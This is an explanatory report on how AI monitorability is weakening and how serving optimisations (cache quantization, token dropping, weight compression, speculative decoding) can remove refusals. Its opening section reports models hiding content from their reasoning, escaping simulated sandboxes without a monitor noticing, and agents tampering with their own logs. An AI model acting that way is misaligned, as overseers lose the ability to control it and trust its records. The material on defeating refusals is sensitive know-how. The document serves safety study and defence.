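Slow, written reasoning has a separate safety benefit because others can read it. A provider can hide the reasoning from users and still have a second model check it for signs that an agent is about to do something it shouldn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "monitorability" for how well overseers can tell what a system is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts a system's actions and outputs as evidence for this, along with any reasoning it writes.

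This record is getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems worth about 6 minutes. Skipping the working also makes answers faster. At 100 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of working keep the user waiting 50 seconds, while a model that needs no working can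 start its answer almost at once. But a monitor then has no working to read, so speed and oversight conflict here.

Models have also become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it unprompted. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all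 the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

That test shows why a provider would want more than a log of actions, though it can't show how much a monitor would gain from reading the reasoning. OpenAI's experience partly illustrates the problem with relying on logs alone. 凤凰网 reports that the company's agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own logs, while their written reasoning stayed transparent. OpenAI also found that agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

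Ri and colleagues found that when a model's written reasoning swung between refusing and complying, 71% to 92% of the swings had no significant effect on the final answer. In such passages, a monitor may be reading about a decision the model has already made. Written reasoning is probably a better guide on long tasks, which a model can't complete without working through the steps. AISI likewise considers monitoring most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

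Keeping a model's effort high is not enough to preserve a record of its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which later trains models using rewards, can give them more control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, so a user may wait just as long while learning less from the written reasoning.

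## Compressing the model's working memory can remove refusals

A model has more text to hold in memory when it reasons for longer, reads long documents or works as an agent. Providers can save memory by storing this material less precisely, which lets a service handle more requests and often write faster. This compression is a speed measure, unlike guards and longer reasoning, which are safety measures that may slow responses. In some tests, compression changed which requests a model refused.

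### What the cache holds

Each of a language model's layers, of which there are often 30 to 80, turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query well:

output = softmax(q·K ÷ √d) × V

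Here q is the query, K and V are the keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. The keys and values are intermediate results that the model stores in the key-value cache for use on later tokens.

The cache grows with every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At the usual two bytes per number, one token takes up 131,072 bytes. A conversation of 22,000 tokens needs 2.9 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens needs about as much memory as the model. A chip with 80 gigabytes, of which the model takes 16, can hold about 22 of the shorter conversations at once.

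Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits. An 8-bit cache takes half the space, so the same chip holds about 44 conversations. It also speeds up generation, because the chip has to read the whole cache for every new token. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, measured this speedup in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. They ran Llama 3.1 8B with eight requests at a time, each with a prompt of about 20,000 tokens. The 8-bit cache raised output from 450 to 518 tokens per second and cut the median gap between tokens from 15.2 to 12.9 milliseconds.

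The gain can be much larger under heavy load. *FlagRot* (2026) measured Qwen3-8B acting as simulated retail agents on one NVIDIA H200 chip. With 64 agents at once, throughput was 1,381 tokens per second with the full-precision cache and 1,468 with an 8-bit cache. With 256 agents, it was 637 and 1,744 respectively, presumably because the full-precision cache no longer fitted in memory.

Kübler and colleagues conclude that 8-bit caches are ready to be the default starting point for many services that handle long texts. They tested mathematics, science questions, programming and retrieval from long documents, but not refusals. Most scores fell by no more than two points.

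### Counting lost refusals

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested refusals in eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Of their 1,894 prompts, 541 test whether a model follows formatting instructions and 250 are harmless questions that sound alarming. The main results come from AdvBench, a public set of 520 plainly harmful requests.

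In most of the tests, the team simulated compression by rounding each key and value to one of the levels that the chosen number of bits allows, then converting it back to 16 bits before the model used it. They left the weights unchanged. The guard model WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200 answers.

A refusal flip is a prompt that a model refuses under one serving configuration and answers under another, or the reverse. Xu and colleagues count only flips towards compliance:

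refusal loss = prompts refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits ÷ prompts refused at 16 bits

The table shows refusal loss on AdvBench and perplexity, a standard quality measure that rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Model | Loss at 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.5 | 44,985 |
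| Mistral 7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.4 | 7.2 |
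| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 10.0 | 10.3 |

No model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals at 8 bits, and every model lost at least half at 2 bits. Between those points, the models differ widely. The smaller Qwen begins to fail at 6 bits. On the team's own set of 19 plainly harmful requests, it refused 18 at full precision but answered 5 of those 18 at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. Gemma 2 kept most of its refusals until 2 bits, where it lost nearly all of them.

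Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen 2.5 7B in vLLM itself, on an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card, with 100 AdvBench prompts. At full precision, it refused 99. One 8-bit setting, E5M2, flipped 30 of those refusals (30.3%), and another, E4M3, flipped seven (7.1%). E5M2 uses more of its eight bits for the range of sizes it can represent, so it has only four steps between one power of two and the next, while E4M3 has eight. Simple 8-bit rounding had lost only 0.2% in the simulation, so an operator can't judge how much precision is left from the label "8-bit" alone.

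The 30.3% result is less typical of real services than it looks. The vLLM documentation describes E4M3 as the more precise of the two formats, and Kübler and colleagues used it for all their tests. According to AWS's documentation for vLLM on Amazon's own chips, cache compression is off by default, and the "fp8" setting means E4M3. An operator who turns on 8-bit compression with that setting therefore gets the format with the 7.1% loss. The 7.1% figure comes from the most fragile of the eleven models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 13.9%.

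### How silent was the collapse?

The paper's central claim is that compression can destroy safety while standard quality scores barely move. Its main example is Mistral 7B, which at 4 bits answered 50 of the 328 requests (15.2%) it had refused at full precision, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But it also refused 44 requests it had previously answered, so its total refusals fell only from 328 to 322 of the 520 requests. Mixtral's total refusal rate was 72.7% both before and after compression.

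Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows why counting flips in one direction can mislead. Kaya forced three small models to begin their replies to harmful requests in a compliant way, then compared each model with a copy whose weights had been compressed to 8 bits. The copies and the originals predicted text almost equally well. The judged label still changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies moved by only about one percentage point, which is within the range of chance. A tiny disturbance can change an early word in a borderline reply, and that word affects the rest of the reply. Kaya therefore runs the same prompts under both conditions, reports the net shift, and compares it with the shift for the harmless 8-bit copy.

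By that standard, compression changed which borderline requests Mistral refused, but its safety didn't collapse. The change still matters to a provider that has tested particular dangerous prompts and expects the model to keep refusing them.

Qwen's refusals on AdvBench fell from 99% to 10% at 4 bits, but its perplexity also rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so anyone who checked quality would have noticed a problem. Even at 6 bits, its perplexity was 1,803 and the share of formatting tests it passed had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. At 4 bits, it also refused 97% of the harmless questions in another test set, which is hard to reconcile with answering most of the harmful ones. Much of its output may have been garbled text, which a classifier can label as either a refusal or an answer. Human raters, who counted gibberish as a refusal, still found a refusal loss of about 90% in their sample, so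 garbled text can't be the whole explanation.

Yi 1.5 9B at 3 bits is a better example of a quiet failure. Its total refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose by about a quarter.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them, would reveal the problem. Using Qwen 2.5 7B, they compressed only the large model's cache. At 4 bits, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 87.5% to zero. They argue that the usual performance figures did not reveal this drop.

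| Cache of the large model | Refusals on AdvBench | Drafted tokens accepted | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 87.5% | 38.8% | 25.3 |
| 8 bits | 85.0% | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| 4 bits | 0.0% | 23.5% | 17.0 |
| 3 bits | 0.0% | 43.4% | 24.2 |

At 3 bits, an operator monitoring acceptance rate and speed would clearly see no sign of a problem, since acceptance was higher than normal and speed almost unchanged. At 4 bits, acceptance fell by two fifths and speed by a third, which an operator with a record of earlier performance would probably investigate. But the operator could not tell from either drop that refusals were affected.

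### Why a few large numbers can erase a refusal

Each position in a key or value list is called a channel. A few channels hold much larger numbers than the rest, and simple compression makes all the channels share one scale. If R is the range of the largest channel, from its lowest value to its highest, and b is the number of bits, then neighbouring levels are this far apart:

step = R ÷ (2^b − 1)

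With 4 bits and a largest range of 100, the step is 100 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.7. A channel that helps the model recognise a harmful request might have values only from −2.5 to 2.5, a range of 5. All of these values are closer to 0 than to the next level, so they are stored as 0 and the channel's signal is lost. With 8 bits the step is 0.39, and the channel's range covers about 13 steps. If the channel had its own scale, even 4 bits would give it steps of 0.33, finer than the 0.39 it gets from the shared 8-bit scale.

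Perplexity can miss the damage because it depends on everything the model represents, while earlier research found that refusal depends on only a few directions in the model's internal activity. Xu and colleagues define α as the signal strength per dimension in the refusal-related directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding noise is spread evenly, the refusal signal is 1/α times more vulnerable than the average one. They state in their abstract that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to the noise, but they got that figure by assuming α lies between 0.001 and 0.01, not by measuring it.

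They also model the sudden collapse. Each refused prompt has a margin m, the distance by which the model's internal score clears the threshold for refusing. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the score, the chance of a flip is

Φ(−m ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When many prompts have similar margins, they start to flip at about the same noise level, and removing one bit roughly doubles the noise. This accounts for a sharp onset, but not for the size of the losses. Because m is positive, the formula can never exceed one half, so random noise alone would flip fewer than half of the refusals. Most of the models lost 80% to 98% at 2 bits. Either the rounding error pushes the model consistently towards compliance, or the model has broken down so badly that a margin no longer describes it.

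Kaya's experiments support the idea that compression shifts behaviour in a consistent direction, at least when the weights are compressed. Random errors of the same size as the real rounding error shifted behaviour in both directions, and these shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift, and scaling the error changed the size of the shift almost in proportion.

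### Finding the damage and repairing it

To find the layers where compression removes the most refusals, Xu and colleagues first compress one layer at a time to 3 bits and leave the others at full precision. In Qwen 2.5 7B, compressing the first layer alone removed 33 of 48 refusals. In Mistral, compressing any one of 12 of the 32 layers removed more than 10% of refusals, while in Gemma no single layer had that effect.

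They then compress the most fragile layer in two ways, once with a single scale for all channels and once with a separate scale for each. The comparison gives a score that they call per-channel reduction:

PCR = 1 − (loss with separate scales ÷ loss with one scale)

A high score means that large numbers in other channels were drowning out the refusal signal. Finer scales should help, so the team gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. A low score suggests that the refusal signal is in the large channels, where finer scales help little, so the team keeps the most fragile layers at 16 bits. Models with damage spread over many layers may need both.

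| Model and cache | Repair | Refusal loss before | Refusal loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4 bits | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 3.5 mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | One scale per 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% |

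The best repairs recover about 97% of the lost refusals. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one chip, and the team found that the repair added under 1% to the delay of a plain 4-bit cache. They measured this by sending 50 prompts to Qwen one at a time, so it doesn't show how the repair would perform on a busy service. The team chose the diagnosis cut-offs using the same models it tested, but the method also worked on OLMo 2, a model it had held back, where finer scales cut the loss of refusals on 200 new prompts from 58% to zero.

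The repair uses more memory than the paper reports. The paper puts the extra memory for Qwen at 7%, but that is the share of layers kept at full precision (2 of 28). Those layers take four times the space of the others, so the cache averages 4.9 bits per number, which is 21% more than a plain 4-bit cache but still less than a third of the original size. With the memory counted correctly, the repair no longer looks worthwhile for Phi. It keeps 15 of Phi's 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3, so the cache averages 9.1 bits per number. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and in the simulation Phi lost only 0.6% of its refusals at 8 bits.

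Placing an instruction to refuse harmful requests at the start of the prompt also helped at 4 bits, cutting Mistral's loss from 15.2% to 0.6% while adding almost no time. The test used only harmful prompts, so it can't rule out that the instruction made Mistral more cautious about everything, as the five-word safety reminder did in the experiments on reasoning. At 2 bits, the instruction increased the loss for four of the nine models tested.

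### Dropping tokens instead of rounding them

Another way to shrink the cache is to discard the entries for some tokens. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, put 2,048 tokens of filler before each of 200 harmful requests, then kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. The share of Qwen 2.5 3B's replies containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 98% to 80.5%, while the refusal rate measured by a trained classifier went from 99% to 99.5%. Human labels matched the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two measures disagreed, because the model was still declining in different words.

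The apparent collapse was therefore a measurement error. On a second set of harmful prompts, however, the classifier measured a drop from 97% to 92.5%. Discarding tokens can also cause other failures. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that models with compressed caches failed to follow some of their instructions and leaked their system prompts, the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that compression made some automated attacks fail, but aggressive merging of cache entries made attacks written by people succeed more often.

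### Compressing the weights

Providers also compress the model's weights, with results that vary as widely as they do for the cache. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and compression format, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the eleven combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality scores stayed about the same. The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose as its refusals disappeared. By contrast, Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models on personal computers, changed refusals by at most 2.7 points, according to the study's AI judge.

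Kaya's paired tests, on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, found smaller shifts in opposite directions. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, against 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. When Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, a 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, against 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant shift.

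The two studies disagree even on the same model. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 23 points, while Kaya found no clear shift from AWQ in that model. The studies used different prompts and different software, and either could explain the disagreement. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found that two compression methods performed alike on one safety test and quite differently on another. *Q-resafe* (2025) suggests that the content of the sample texts some methods use during compression can also affect the result. A provider can therefore infer little about safety from the number of bits. Kaya concludes that each compressed build has to be compared with its original.

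### A trade-off only at the extreme

Losing refusals to compression is a trade-off only if no equally fast configuration keeps them. Such configurations seem to exist for an 8-bit cache. The simulated losses at 8 bits were small for every model, and the larger loss in vLLM depended on the number format. vLLM also lets operators calibrate the scales on sample data or keep sensitive layers at full precision. In *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026), calibration removed most of the small rise in perplexity that an 8-bit cache caused on long texts, without changing the speed, but nobody has yet shown that it also restores refusals.

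Compressing the cache from 8 bits to 4 may not add much speed. In *FlagRot*'s comparable runs with 256 agents on the H200, 4-bit caches ranged from 22% slower to 9% faster than an 8-bit cache. On a service with much longer conversations, where even an 8-bit cache fills the memory, 4 bits would help more, and a repaired 4-bit cache would be worth the effort for a model like Qwen.

At 2 bits, the conflict between safety and capacity looks real for some models. Xu and colleagues tested KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale. With KIVI, Gemma and Mistral Small lost 3% or less of their refusals, but DeepSeek still lost 66% and Qwen 62%. A provider that needs a 2-bit cache for DeepSeek or Qwen would be giving up safety for capacity, at least until someone finds a better method.

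The rest is better described as a fault that few people measure. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that its 4-bit method matched full precision on perplexity and task accuracy. It notes that compression can remove refusals while barely changing perplexity, but it did not test for this. Accuracy can also drop unnoticed. Kübler and colleagues found that vLLM's 8-bit setting, which had been available for some time, cut accuracy on one long-document test from 91% to 13% on a common type of chip. Their fix raised accuracy to 89%.

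How often this fault reaches the public is unknown. None of these studies tested a commercial service, and nearly all the models are open models from 2023 to 2025. The largest, Qwen 2.5 72B, kept almost all its AdvBench refusals when its working memory was compressed to as low as 3 bits. Most tests recorded whether a model refused but not whether its answer would have helped anyone do harm. None included the separate guards that would catch some of those answers.

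A service would need about five minutes to generate 256-token answers to all 520 AdvBench prompts at the 450 tokens per second that Kübler and colleagues measured at full precision. Running these prompts and a set of harmless ones before and after a change in compression would expose a collapse like Qwen's, but detecting a shift of one or two points would take far more prompts.

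## Speculative decoding left refusals almost unchanged

Compressing the cache changes the numbers a model computes with, so its answers can change too. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. In its original form, the technique does not change the large model's choice of words, apart from rounding errors. Google uses it in the AI Overviews of its search engine, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), and serving programs such as vLLM support it.

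### Drafting and checking

A chip spends much of each pass through a model fetching the weights from memory, so processing six tokens in one pass takes barely longer than processing one. If the small model drafts five tokens, the large model can compute in a single pass the probability it would have given each one. The service keeps the drafted tokens up to the first rejection and adds one token from the large model, so each pass yields one to six tokens.

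If every drafted token has the same chance a of acceptance and the small model drafts k at a time, the average yield per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 5, that is about 3.7 tokens. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) made a model with 11 billion parameters 2.3 to 3.4 times faster, using a draft model less than a hundredth of its size. The large model does more arithmetic, about 1.6 times as much when a = 0.8 and k = 5, because the work on rejected tokens is wasted. The method therefore helps only when the chips have spare computing power.

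The safety question is whether the small model, which usually refuses less reliably, can influence the answer. Let p be the large model's probability for a drafted token and q the small model's. The service accepts the token with probability

min(1, p ÷ q)

After a rejection, speculative decoding draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model proposes too rarely, each weighted by p − q, the large model's probability minus the small model's. Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or a harmful answer, and the large model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and the small one with probability 0.5.

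| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability (p) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Small model's probability (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of acceptance once drafted | 1 | 0.2 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chosen as a replacement | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The small model drafts compliance half the time, and the service accepts that draft one time in five, so it complies with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The rejected drafts, which have probability 0.4, become refusals because refusing is the only token that the small model proposes less often than the large model would. The resulting probabilities match the large model's exactly.

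The same holds for any number of tokens. The chance that a token is drafted and accepted is q × min(1, p ÷ q), which equals the smaller of p and q. The replacement step adds whatever is missing from p, so the total is always p. Even a small model that always drafted compliance would waste time but leave the refusal rate unchanged, because the service would accept the draft 10% of the time and replace it with a refusal the other 90%.

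This guarantee covers the large model as it actually runs. If cache compression has already removed the model's refusals, as it did for Qwen 2.5 7B at 4 bits, speculative decoding reproduces the compressed model's behavior.

### A direct test of refusals

Speculative decoding software can depart from the mathematics, so Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, compared answers with and without it in vLLM, using three pairs of Llama and Qwen models. The larger model in each pair had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Of the 953 prompts, 468 tested safety, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that invite social bias. The rest tested general knowledge.

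Kadadekar describes this main experiment as 16,783 paired samples. Of these, 4,765 are answers from models running alone, and the other 12,018 come from running the same prompts repeatedly under different settings. The samples therefore provide much less independent information than 16,783 separate prompts would.

With the exact acceptance rule, 90.66% of 2,859 answers were byte-identical to those the large model gave alone. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding. A chip that adds numbers in a different order gets a slightly different sum, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. Only 10 of the 267 answers received a different safety label, which is 0.35% of all comparisons and 0.7% of those that tested safety. Refusal rates on AdvBench, the set of plainly harmful requests also used in the cache tests, were the same with and without speculative decoding, at 79%,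 97% and 98% for the three model pairs.

Kadadekar also reports Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, values below 0.2 count as trivial. His largest value for AdvBench refusals was 0.024, which corresponds to a fall from 79% to 78%, and it came from changing the number format of the calculations, not from speculative decoding.

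In the most hostile test, he trained a draft model on human preference data with the labels reversed, so it learned to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft model. When he paired it with Llama 3.2 3B, all 4,006 answers were identical to those from the pairing with the ordinary draft model. This follows mathematically at temperature zero, where the large model gives one token a probability of 1 and every other token 0, so the service rejects any draft token that differs from the large model's choice.

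The perfect match is slightly surprising, because a draft model that disagrees more often with the large model should change which tokens the large model checks together, and so change the rounding. Rounding altered 9% of answers when Kadadekar first switched speculative decoding on. A lower acceptance rate with the harmful draft would confirm that vLLM was using it.

### No difference found, or no difference?

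When the same prompts run under two conditions, McNemar's test ignores every prompt whose result stayed the same. It asks whether the prompts that changed went mostly one way. If the change of condition has no effect, each direction is equally likely, as with a coin toss. Four changes that split three to one give

p-value = 2 × (4 + 1) ÷ 16 = 0.625

because 5 of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses contain at least three heads, and the test counts both directions.

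Kadadekar applied the test to a second vLLM setting, typical acceptance, which allows more drafted tokens through when the model samples at random. Between two and four of the 953 results changed for each pair of models, and the p-values were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. None of these could have been significant, because it takes at least six changes, all in the same direction, to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the reassuring evidence is the small number of changes.

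A test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. If a model refuses 16 of 20 harmful prompts in one configuration and 12 of 20 different ones in another, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, despite the gap of 20 percentage points. In equivalence testing, the researcher first chooses a margin, here 3 percentage points either way, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The configurations count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3 points.

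This standard is hard to meet with a small test set. Suppose a model refuses 79 of 100 prompts in both configurations. If the two sets of answers were separate samples, the interval would run from about −9.5 to +9.5 points, so the test would fail despite an observed difference of zero. Pairing the answers by prompt helps a great deal. If none of the 100 prompts flips, a true flip rate above 3% is unlikely, because at such a rate the chance of seeing no flips would be under 5%.

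Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 comparisons passed. He attributes the two failures to quirks of knowledge tests on which both configurations scored 100%, which would be a remarkable result for models this small. One pass in a follow-up experiment is also doubtful. Changing the number format moved the result on 120 jailbreak prompts by 2.7 points. An interval around 2.7 could stay under 3 only if it were extremely narrow, and a single prompt in that set is worth 0.8 points.

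He estimates that the smallest effect he could reliably detect was 7.4 to 8.3 points per pair of models, more than twice his margin. That is roughly what the formula for two separate samples gives with 468 prompts, but a paired comparison can detect smaller effects. The count of flips is better evidence than either test. Even if all 10 safety flips had been towards harmful answers, the combined rate would have moved by only 0.7 points.

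However, the result applies to a narrow range of conditions. Kadadekar worked alone, nobody has repeated the study, and his models are far smaller than commercial ones. He also ran Llama 3.1 70B with an 8-billion-parameter draft, and it refused 83.9% of harmful requests, but he never ran the 70B model without the draft for comparison. That figure comes from 700 answers to 100 prompts, each run under seven settings, so the true uncertainty is larger than his interval of 80.9% to 86.4%. Half of his 48,072 follow-up answers came from rerunning the tests with new random seeds, which have no effect at temperature zero.

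The lack of random sampling is probably the most important gap, because chat services usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the two-token example, a software fault that doubled the chance of complying from 0.1 to 0.2 might never show up at temperature zero, where the model always refuses. The proof covers random sampling, but checking the software would require generating many answers to each prompt and comparing refusal rates, since the answers would no longer be expected to match word for word.

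### Looser acceptance costs more safety than quality

A service that wants more speed than the exact rule allows can multiply q by a factor l between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p, as Leviathan and colleagues describe. With l = 0.5, the chance of accepting a drafted compliance in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, and the chance of a harmful answer doubles to 0.2. With l = 0.1, the service accepts every draft, and the chance of a harmful answer is 0.5, the same as the small model's. For their translation model, Leviathan and colleagues give speedups of 2.5 times with the exact rule, 3.1 with l = 0.5 and 5 with l = 0.1.

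They point out that no token can become more than 1/l times as likely as it is under the large model, so extremely rare tokens stay rare. This limit does little to protect refusals, because a borderline harmful answer may already have a probability of 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested six published looser rules at settings from strict to very loose. They scored each result by the share of the large model's advantage over the small one that remained, where 100% matches the large model and 0% matches the small one. The table shows averages over the six rules.

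| Large model and test | Advantage kept, exact rule | Advantage kept, looser rules | Speedup, exact rule | Speedup, looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, jailbreaks | 102% | 78% | 1.05 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompt injection | 92% | 70% | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3 8B, programming | 95% | 87% | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 100% | 93% | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | 91% | 68% | 1.33 | 1.74 |
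| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt injection | 98% | 76% | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 93% | 81% | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 98% | 92% | 1.76 | 1.85 |

Converted back to attack success rates, the results show that the looser rules raised successful jailbreaks from 10.5% to about 26% on Qwen and from 8.5% to about 34% on Llama. A provider that checked only maths and programming scores would have seen much smaller losses.

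The looser rules also gained little speed on ordinary work, between 0% and 7% on the maths and programming tests. They gained much more on jailbreaks and prompt injections, where the exact rule saves the least time, presumably because the two models disagree more often and the exact rule rejects more drafts. Going by these averages, a provider would give up a lot of protection for almost no benefit to honest users, although the loosest settings run faster than the average.

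Zhang and colleagues ran these tests at temperature zero, where Kadadekar found that vLLM's typical acceptance changed almost nothing. The results are compatible because several of Zhang and colleagues' rules accept a token that isn't the large model's top choice, even at temperature zero. One rule accepts the large model's second choice if it scores close to the first.

The exact rule didn't match ordinary decoding perfectly either. Llama resisted about 84% of the 200 jailbreak prompts with exact speculative decoding and 91.5% without it. The proof doesn't predict this gap of about 15 prompts. Rounding in batches of 32 requests could have contributed, and so could inconsistency in the AI judge that scored the answers.

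Most of the lost protection can be recovered with little loss of speed. Zhang and colleagues found that the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, whereas a mistake in a calculation can happen anywhere. They therefore used the exact rule for the opening tokens and the looser one afterwards. Applying the exact rule to the first token was enough to restore Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks. Llama needed it on the first four, which brought it back to the large model's level and lowered the speedup by less than 0.01. With the exact rule on only the first token, Llama 3.3 70B kept 96% of its advantage against prompt injection, up from 51%, but only 69% of its advantage against jailbreaks, up from 57%.

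An attacker who knows about this defence could ask for a harmless opening and put the harmful part after it. When the team tested this with prompt injections and 12 strict tokens, Qwen resisted 60.5% of the injections, compared with 62.5% without speculative decoding and 41.5% with looser rules alone.

### A safer draft model

The small model can also be the safer of the two. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. They then used it as the draft model for larger models that lacked this ability, and deliberately let it influence the answer.

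Their method tracks how often the two models agree over each group of seven tokens. Agreement is usually high on harmless requests. On a jailbreak, the large model tends to play along while the small one refuses, so agreement drops and the method gives the small model more weight. The score of each candidate token is

score = P + α × (S − P)

where P is the large model's probability, S is the small model's, and α is 0.3 in normal operation and 0.8 when agreement is low. If an attack has pushed the large model's chance of complying to 0.9 while the small model's is 0.1, the score for complying is 0.66 in normal operation and 0.26 in the safer mode.

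Wang and colleagues attacked the models by forcing the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and letting them continue.

| Large model | Attack success, alone | Attack success, with safer draft | Time per token | Maths score, alone and with safer draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 5.8% | 0.89 times | 15.9%, 13.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 5.5% | 0.71 times | 32.3%, 26.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 0.92 times | 24.6%, 22.4% |

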